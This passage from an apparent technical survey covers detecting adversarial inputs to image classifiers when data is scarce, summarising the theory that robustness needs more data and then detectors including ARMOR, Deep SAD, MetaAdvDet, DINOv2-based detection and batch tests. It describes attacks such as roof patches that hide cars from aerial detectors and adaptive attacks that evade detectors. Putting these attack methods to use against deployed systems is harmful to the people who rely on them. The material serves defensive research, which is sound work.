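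Their remedy uses an adversarial autoencoder, which trains a discriminator to make the latent codes follow a chosen distribution. The method repeatedly removes the 2% of training images with the most unusual codes and continues training on the rest, then trains the network to reproduce the most unusual of these removed images badly. With 1% twos among the training images, balanced accuracy rose to 0.94. Most of that gain did not depend on removing images, since an adversarial autoencoder that kept them all scored 0.91. That autoencoder also had a code of two numbers instead of 32 and trained for 1,000 passes instead of 4,000, which probably reduced memorisation.

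Removing unusual images does more harm when the training set is small. Ten rounds of removing 2% can remove up to a fifth of the set. If 5% of the images are anomalous and the method finds all of them, three out of four removed images are still normal. A set of 300 would lose 45 good images, probably including the rare ones that are most useful for training the detector.

Wang, Du and colleagues found that their VAE-based detector's performance fell most when anomalies made up more than 3% of the training data. A one-class support vector machine handled this contamination better than the three autoencoder-based methods they tested, because it can leave some training points outside its boundary, while an autoencoder is trained to reproduce every one.

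### Why robustness needs more data

Detection needs even more data when the attacker takes the detector into account. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even a very simple classification problem can need far more examples when someone attacks the inputs.

In their model, an input is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. An unknown vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$ is the centre of one class, and $-\theta$ is the centre of the other. Each input is its class centre plus random noise,

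$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z,\qquad \sigma=c\,d^{1/4},$$

where $z$ is standard normal and $c$ is a small constant. When $d$ is large, the noise in each number is much greater than the signal, which is about 1.

One labelled example is nevertheless enough to classify new inputs well. The classifier uses $w=yx$ and assigns a new input $x'$ to the class given by the sign of $\langle w,x'\rangle$, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The signal contributes $\|\theta\|^2=d$ to this sum. The noise terms partly cancel and contribute only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$, which is smaller than $d$ if $c$ is small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most 1% with high probability.

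Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. Moving each one against the sign of the matching entry of $w$ lowers the sum by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The entries of $w$ are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so this is about $\varepsilon\sigma d$, and it exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ labelled examples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt n$. To keep the attacker's effect below the signal, we need roughly

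$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma d}{\sqrt n}<d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2=c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

The number of examples needed for robust classification therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, while ordinary classification still needs only one. An ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so it would require about seven times as many examples for the same perturbation budget.

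A cleverer learning method would not avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if

$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

for another constant $c_2$, every method has an average error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is practically a coin toss. The proof uses the best estimate of $\theta$ that the examples allow. With few examples, every entry of this estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Both classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples. The attacker does not even need to know which classifier is in use.

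Experiments on real images show the same tendency, even though these don't form two clouds of random noise. As models were trained on more images of house numbers, from a set of more than 600,000, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

MNIST is an exception, and Schmidt and colleagues explain why with a second model, in which every value is either −1 or +1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a network with a similar rounding step needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A detector that works with a small training set on MNIST may therefore fail when trained on the same number of photographs.

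Tramèr's proof implies that the lower limit on $n$ also applies to detectors, with $\varepsilon$ halved. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the limit by four, but the limit still grows with $\sqrt d$ as before.

The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into how often the classifier is wrong on clean inputs and how often a perturbation changes its answer. Only the first part depends on labels. That helps a hospital with thousands of undiagnosed scans, but not one with 300 scans in total.

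More data does not always improve a robust model's accuracy on clean inputs. In simple models like those above, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra examples can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that extra examples can even lower a robust model's clean accuracy. These results do not contradict the finding that accuracy under attack needs more data, because they concern only clean inputs.

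### A defence built from 780 aerial images

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect an object detector, a model that finds cars in aerial images and draws boxes around them. The attacker prints a patch and puts it on a car's roof so that the model misses the car. They had only 780 labelled images for training and 63 for testing from the camera at one site, and 541 in all from another.

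An existing defence trains a generative model to approximate the manifold of natural images, then uses it to create realistic adversarial examples for training. Wang, Lau and colleagues ruled this out because, they state, training such a model takes about 10,000 images even when it starts from a pretrained one, and ready-made models come with no guarantees for a specific application. They describe "a separately trained generative model" as out of reach at the sites that would use the defence.

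ARMOR instead uses the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars. It blacks out everything outside the boxes so that the model has to rely on the cars. It also places patches of random pixels on the cars. The last round of training adds the original pictures, because a model trained only on blacked-out backgrounds raises many false alarms on normal ones. The table shows the model's average confidence that a car is present. A model normally reports a car when its confidence exceeds 0.5.

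| Patch on the car | Ordinary fine-tuning | Other defences | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| Made without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| Made with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | up to 0.30 | 0.62 |

Stronger attacks by the same researchers reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual cut-off. Against printed patches, made without knowledge of the defence, its confidence averaged 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning.

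ARMOR makes the object detector itself harder to fool and does not flag attacks, so its success is little evidence about anomaly detection. The case against a generative model is also weaker when the model is used for detecting attacks, because an autoencoder needs no labels. Wang, Lau and colleagues explain that labels are scarce at these sites but raw footage is abundant. Someone would still have to make sure the footage was free of patches, and frames from one fixed camera are so similar that even thousands of them contain limited variety. In the earlier stop-sign experiment, 780 images were enough to train a plain autoencoder, but not AnoGAN. Wang, Lau and colleagues did not test an autoencoder trained on the unlabelled footage.

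## Making do with few labels and borrowed data

ARMOR compensated for having only 780 images by reusing boxes that people had already drawn around the cars. Other methods use confirmed anomalies, older attacks, a pretrained network, or queries that a service already receives. Each method eases one shortage but usually depends on having plenty of something else.

### A few labelled anomalies

A service that follows up its alerts will eventually have a few confirmed attacks. An ordinary classifier trained on them would mostly learn to recognise similar attacks. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the classifier's assumption that similar inputs belong to the same class and each class forms a cluster. That is reasonable for normal data, but anomalies need not resemble one another.

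Their method, Deep SAD, adds labelled examples to Deep SVDD, which maps normal inputs close to a centre $c$. The training data are $n$ unlabelled inputs $x_i$, most of them normal, and $m$ labelled inputs $\tilde{x}_j$, with $\tilde{y}_j=+1$ for a normal input and $-1$ for an anomaly. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\|\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\|^2\Big)^{\tilde{y}_j}.$$

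For a labelled normal input, the second sum contains the squared distance to the centre, as in Deep SVDD. For a labelled anomaly, the exponent of $-1$ inverts the squared distance, so the term is large near the centre and shrinks towards zero far away. Training therefore pushes known anomalies away from the centre without pulling them towards each other. With no labelled data, Deep SAD is identical to Deep SVDD.

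A few anomalies can have a large effect. If $u$ is the squared distance and $\eta=1$, the loss has a slope of 1 for a normal input and $-1/u^2$ for an anomaly. At distance 0.1, the slope for an anomaly is therefore 10,000 times as steep as for a normal input. At distance 1 the two slopes are equal in size, and at distance 3 the slope for an anomaly is almost zero. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance of each anomaly, but training diverged because moving the anomalies further out could lower the loss without limit.

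They report appreciable gains from even a little labelled data on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and other standard benchmarks. But these are ordinary anomalies, and adversarial inputs are harder for the network to separate from normal ones. Suppose a photograph and its attacked copy are 0.30 apart in L2 norm. To map the photograph within 1 of the centre and the copy beyond 2, the network must stretch the perturbation by a factor of more than three. An attacker who knows the network may be able to use the same sensitivity to move the copy back with another small change.

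*Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) uses Deep SAD to detect electrical arcs between a train's current collector and the overhead wire. The paper mentions the 95th percentile of the training scores as a possible threshold, but this can be too low if the detector has memorised its training data. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) checks alarms from Deep SVDD or Deep SAD by computing a p-value for each flagged input. The p-value accounts for the detector having selected the input for its high score, but the method assumes normally distributed data.

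How much a few labels help depends on whether future anomalies resemble the labelled ones. *ADBench* (2022) compares detectors trained with no labelled anomalies to detectors trained with some or all of them labelled. In a training set with 200 anomalies, its 10% setting labels 20 and leaves the other 180 mixed in with the unlabelled data. This realistically represents an organisation that has caught some attacks and missed more. But the labelled and unlabelled anomalies come from the same dataset, so the comparison provides little evidence about an attacker who changes methods after being caught. With Learning to Detect, extra labels helped against one jailbreak and hurt against another.

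Outlier exposure replaces labelled anomalies with borrowed ones. The developer trains the detector to separate normal data from a large, unrelated collection. For an X-ray detector, this could be a set of everyday photographs. With Deep SAD, the developer would give all the unrelated images the label $-1$. The images need no manual labelling, and the method should help the detector catch inputs such as a photograph of a dog sent to an X-ray classifier.

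Training on unrelated images looks much less promising for detecting an adversarial X-ray. A network can tell X-rays from holiday photographs without examining the fine detail that a perturbation changes, so this training does little to make it sensitive to that detail. Borrowed perturbations would be a closer substitute for adversarial inputs, and Perturbation Forgery uses FGSM in this way.

### Adapting to a new attack from a few examples

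A defender with access to the target model can generate many examples of old attacks but may have only one or two examples of a new one. *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses meta-learning, which trains a detector to adapt quickly to new attacks.

Training uses many small tasks, each with clean images and images from one randomly chosen attack. Every task has a support set for learning and a query set for checking the result. A master network has weights $\theta$, and training repeats these steps:

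1. For each of 30 tasks, copy the master network and train the copy on the support set for 12 steps.
2. Compute the gradient $G_i$ of the copy's loss on the query set of task $i$.
3. Add up the gradients and update the master network with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\sum_i G_i$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate.

This moves the master network towards weights that a short round of training can turn into a good detector. When a new attack appears, the defender trains a copy for 20 steps on one or five attacked images and the same number of clean ones.

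Ma and colleagues trained on nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and tested on five others, including DeepFool and EAD. They report F1 scores with clean images as the positive class, which inflates the scores. If half the test images are clean, a detector that never flags anything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

| Test images | Ordinary network, 1 example | Ordinary network, 5 examples | MetaAdvDet, 1 example | MetaAdvDet, 5 examples |
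|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On CIFAR-10 with one example, MetaAdvDet is barely better than flagging nothing. With five examples, its score of 0.79 would mean missing 21% of attacks and flagging 21% of clean images, if the two error rates were equal. That false-alarm rate is far above the 1% in the service example, which was already too high.

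On CIFAR-10, the method did best when the new attack looked very different from the training attacks. With five examples of the new attack, it scored 0.92 on one that shifts pixels around instead of changing their colours, but 0.74 on NewtonFool, which follows gradients as most of the training attacks do. So labelled attacks can help against unfamiliar ones, at least when the defender also has a few examples of the new attack.

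Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised against the classifier and the master network together. The defender then learned from one or five of the resulting images. F1 was at least 0.92 on MNIST, but between 0.55 and 0.63 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than flagging nothing. Even the MNIST result assumes that the attacker moves first and never responds, since nobody attacked the detector after it had adapted.

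Only the new attack requires fewer labelled examples. For CIFAR-10, the training data included more than 42,000 adversarial images from each of eight attacks and about 29,000 from the ninth. Some of this training also helps with other datasets. A detector trained on attacked MNIST digits reached an F1 of 0.87 on attacked images of clothing after five examples, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary network.

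### Few-shot detection with pretrained features

When clean images are scarce, a developer can borrow features from a vision foundation model, a large network trained for general use. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied a detector that needs one to eight normal images of a product. The detector uses DINOv2, a foundation model trained without labels, and leaves its weights unchanged.

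The detector works like PatchCore but takes its patch features from DINOv2, which divides an image into 1,024 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. It compares patches by cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of their feature vectors. An image's score is the average of its highest 1% of patch distances, or about ten patches. Even four normal images provide 4,096 stored patches for comparison.

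On MVTec AD, this method achieves an AUROC of 96.5% with one normal image per product, 97.5% with four and 98.0% with eight. PatchCore needed a few hundred images to reach 99.1%. Good borrowed features can therefore replace most of the normal data when defects show up as strange patches. With four normal images, the method scores lower on two other industrial collections, reaching 91.2% on VisA and 78.7% on MPDD.

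An attack on the detector itself defeats these methods. Khan and Krawczyk raised the anomaly scores of normal areas and lowered those of defects, using perturbations with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. Gradient descent does not work well directly on nearest-neighbour distances, because the nearest stored patch can change whenever the image does, so they trained a small network to predict the distances and followed its gradients instead.

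| Dataset, four normal images | No attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Attacker targets the defence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

An AUROC of 25.8% means that a normal image usually scores as more anomalous than a defective one. But the attacker altered both kinds of image. An attacker who only wanted to get defective parts past inspection would have no reason to alter the normal images, so the AUROC would probably fall less.

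The defence has two parts. It scores eight versions of the image, shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score for each patch, because the shifts put the perturbation out of line with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches. It also trains a small network $h$ to repair features. For the clean features $p$ of a patch and the features $\tilde{p}$ of a noisy or attacked copy, training minimises the average of

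$$\|h(\tilde{p})-p\|^2+\|h(p)-p\|^2 .$$

The second term penalises changes that $h$ makes to features that are already clean. With four normal images, the defence lowered AUROC by at most 2.4 points when there was no attack.

Khan and Krawczyk slightly understate the data used when they describe the defence as using only those few normal images. The repair network learns partly from attacked images made with the distance-predicting network, which was trained on 50 further normal images.

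More normal images made the defence stronger. On MVTec AD, the AUROC under attack rose from 65.1% with one normal image to 82.6% with eight, while the AUROC without an attack hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect from Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy. PatchGuard, which uses adversarial training and the full set of normal images, scored 68.3% under attack on MVTec AD, 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD. Borrowed features made up for the missing data on MVTec AD, but not on VisA or MPDD.

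None of these attacks targeted a classifier that the detector was supposed to protect. A detector that relies on a memory bank of DINOv2 features might miss such an attack, since features that identify objects reliably tend to change little when pixels change slightly. The pretrained diffusion models used in EPS-AD are more promising for this purpose because they model fine detail.

### Checking the examples of a few-shot classifier

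Few-shot classifiers are useful when class labels are scarce. They learn to compare images by training on many other classes, and then need only a support set of about five labelled images for each new class. But the support set is also a new target for attackers. If they alter its images once, the classifier may mislabel every later image of that class, even though those later images are unaltered.

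*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) used an autoencoder to look for altered support sets. Checking whether the five images in a set agree with each other does not work, because altered images can agree more than clean ones. The follow-up, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), took one image from each support set and had the classifier label it using the rest. One classifier was right for 78% of clean photographs and 100% of those altered with PGD.

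The detector sets aside one image $Q$ and passes the other four, $S$, through a filter $r$. It then measures how much the classifier's raw scores $h$ for $Q$ change:

$$U=\|h(r(S),Q)-h(S,Q)\|_1 .$$

This resembles MagNet's divergence test, but filters the examples the classifier learned from instead of the image it has to label. Filtering should disrupt the unusually strong agreement among altered examples but make little difference to clean ones.

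An autoencoder trained only to copy pixels did poorly as the filter. Tan and colleagues therefore trained it to preserve the classifier's features as well. If $\hat{x}$ is the copy of an image $x$, and $f$ and $\hat{f}$ are the features of the two, the loss for one image is

$$0.01\,\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(x)}}+\frac{\|f-\hat{f}\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(f)}} .$$

Vacanti and Van Looveren had reached a similar conclusion about pixel error with ordinary classifiers. This loss needs no labels of its own.

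Across three few-shot classifiers and two image collections, the AUROC was at least 0.997 against PGD with a budget of 12/255 and between 0.94 and 0.999 against a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. A median filter, which needs no training, also worked well, but the autoencoder beat it in every test on two of the three classifiers. Checking only whether the label of $Q$ changed was far less reliable, with AUROCs as low as 0.33.

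Detection weakened when the attacker altered only one of the five images. One time in five, the detector sets that image aside as $Q$ and does not filter it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several splits. Altering a single image also does less damage to the classifier.

The method needs only five images of the new class, but the autoencoder first learned from clean images of 64 other classes in one collection and 100 in the other. It still worked on unfamiliar classes, which is encouraging for anyone with plenty of related data. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier but did not try to fool the filter.

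### Comparing a batch with a clean reference set

A service with few labels may still receive many queries. Twenty slightly unusual inputs can together be strong evidence, even if none alone would justify an alarm. A batch test checks whether a batch $Y$ of $m$ inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as a reference set $X$ of $n$ clean ones.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It needs a statistic $T(X,Y)$ that is large when the sets differ, and it can find its own threshold by shuffling:

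1. Pool all $n+m$ inputs.
2. Divide them at random into new sets of size $n$ and $m$, and compute $T$ for these sets.
3. Repeat this $R$ times and count the number of shuffles, $b$, for which $T$ is at least as high as for the real sets.
4. Flag the batch if $(1+b)/(R+1)\le\alpha$.

If every input comes from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, so the real split is no more likely than a shuffled one to give an extreme value. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$. With 100 shuffles and $\alpha=5\%$, the test flags a batch when at most four shuffles match or exceed the real value.

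This is attractive when clean data are scarce, because the guarantee holds for any size of reference set. But, as with a calibration set, the guarantee holds only on average across such sets, so a service that keeps using one unrepresentative set can have a higher false-alarm rate for as long as it does so.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function $\kappa$ that measures how similar two inputs are,

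$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ come from the batch. The value is high when inputs resemble others from their own set more than they resemble those from the other set. Recent versions compare activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

The MMD test needs large batches. Zhou and colleagues found that it flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mostly detects a shift in the activations' average, whereas attacks often change their spread.

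USAD, the test that they published in June 2026, therefore combines two other statistics. One compares the spread of the two sets. For a set $Z$, let

$$V(Z)=\text{average of }\kappa(z,z)\;-\;\text{average of }\kappa(z,z')\text{ over pairs of different inputs}.$$

The statistic is $(V(X)-V(Y))^2$. Their similarity function gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself, so $V$ is one minus the average similarity between different inputs.

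The other statistic measures how sensitive each image is to noise by adding faint random noise to it 200 times and recording how the activations vary. Adversarial images often lie close to a boundary between classes, so noise should affect them differently from clean ones. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each statistic flagged on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 4/255 and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

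| Statistic | Unaware attacker, 10 images | Unaware attacker, 50 images | Adaptive attacker, 10 images | Adaptive attacker, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 29% | 83% | not tested | not tested |
| Spread | 100% | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Sensitivity to noise | 49% | 100% | 39% | 91% |

Spread alone can catch an unaware attacker from ten images, but it is easy to evade. Combining the two statistics keeps full power at ten images and resists adaptive PGD much better than either does alone.

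That result needs some caution, because the PGD attacks in this study ran for only five steps. When Zhou and colleagues tried an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack with 200 steps per image, USAD flagged only 45% of batches, even with 50 images in each. A recent detector that examines images one at a time caught none from the same kind of attack.

Clean images in the batch dilute the evidence. If a share $\eta$ of the batch is adversarial, the chance of missing it falls roughly as

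$$\exp\!\big(-C\,N\eta^2\Delta^2\big),\qquad N=\frac{nm}{n+m},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how strongly the attack affects the statistic and $C$ is a constant. Halving the share of attacks therefore means that $N$ has to be four times as large. But $N$ can never exceed the number of clean reference images, however many queries arrive. With 100 reference images, $N$ is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, so twenty times as many queries give less than three times as much evidence.

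Tests with 100 reference images and a PGD budget of 8/255 show how quickly this becomes a problem:

| Share of the batch that is adversarial | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

When 1% of the inputs in a batch were adversarial, USAD flagged at most 9% of batches, whatever the batch size, which is not much above the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, nine out of ten batches of 1,000 would contain no attack.

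Batch tests make more sense against someone who sends many altered inputs from one account, provided that the service groups its queries by account. The test does not identify which inputs are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank them by their contribution to the statistic, but without any guarantee. (Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors that accept or refuse individual inputs, so it doesn't directly limit a test that only judges batches.)

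Harmless changes can also trigger an alarm, because the test checks for any difference from the reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes, the spread statistic flagged 9.8% of batches and the noise statistic 7.8%, instead of the intended 5%. When the threshold was raised so that only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, the test still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

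However, the service can raise the threshold this way only if it already has examples of the harmless change. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild case, and a new scanner could alter the data much more. Grouping by account adds another problem, because someone who photographs only their cat sends batches that look very different from a varied reference set.

### Matching the remedy to the shortage

When labelled attacks are scarce, Deep SAD can use the few that exist, and MetaAdvDet can adapt to a new attack if the defender can generate plenty of older ones. SAEgis worked with about 100 attacked images. Outlier exposure, support-set filtering and batch tests need no attacks for training. For small perturbations of ordinary photographs, the evidence is strongest for batch tests, but only when many of the inputs in a batch are adversarial.

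When class labels are scarce, support-set filtering protects classifiers that learn each class from five examples, but training the classifier still requires labelled images of many other classes. Deep SAD needs only labels that mark whether an example is normal, and DINOv2 memories need only normal images. Batch tests need no new class labels if a trained classifier is already available.

The options are fewest when clean inputs are scarce. With pretrained features, detecting factory defects takes only a handful of clean images. A pretrained diffusion model may similarly reduce the number needed to detect adversarial photographs, if it was trained on similar images. A batch test can work with 50 to 100 reference images. Deep SAD and outlier exposure still need a substantial normal training set, and MetaAdvDet needs one at least for its initial training.
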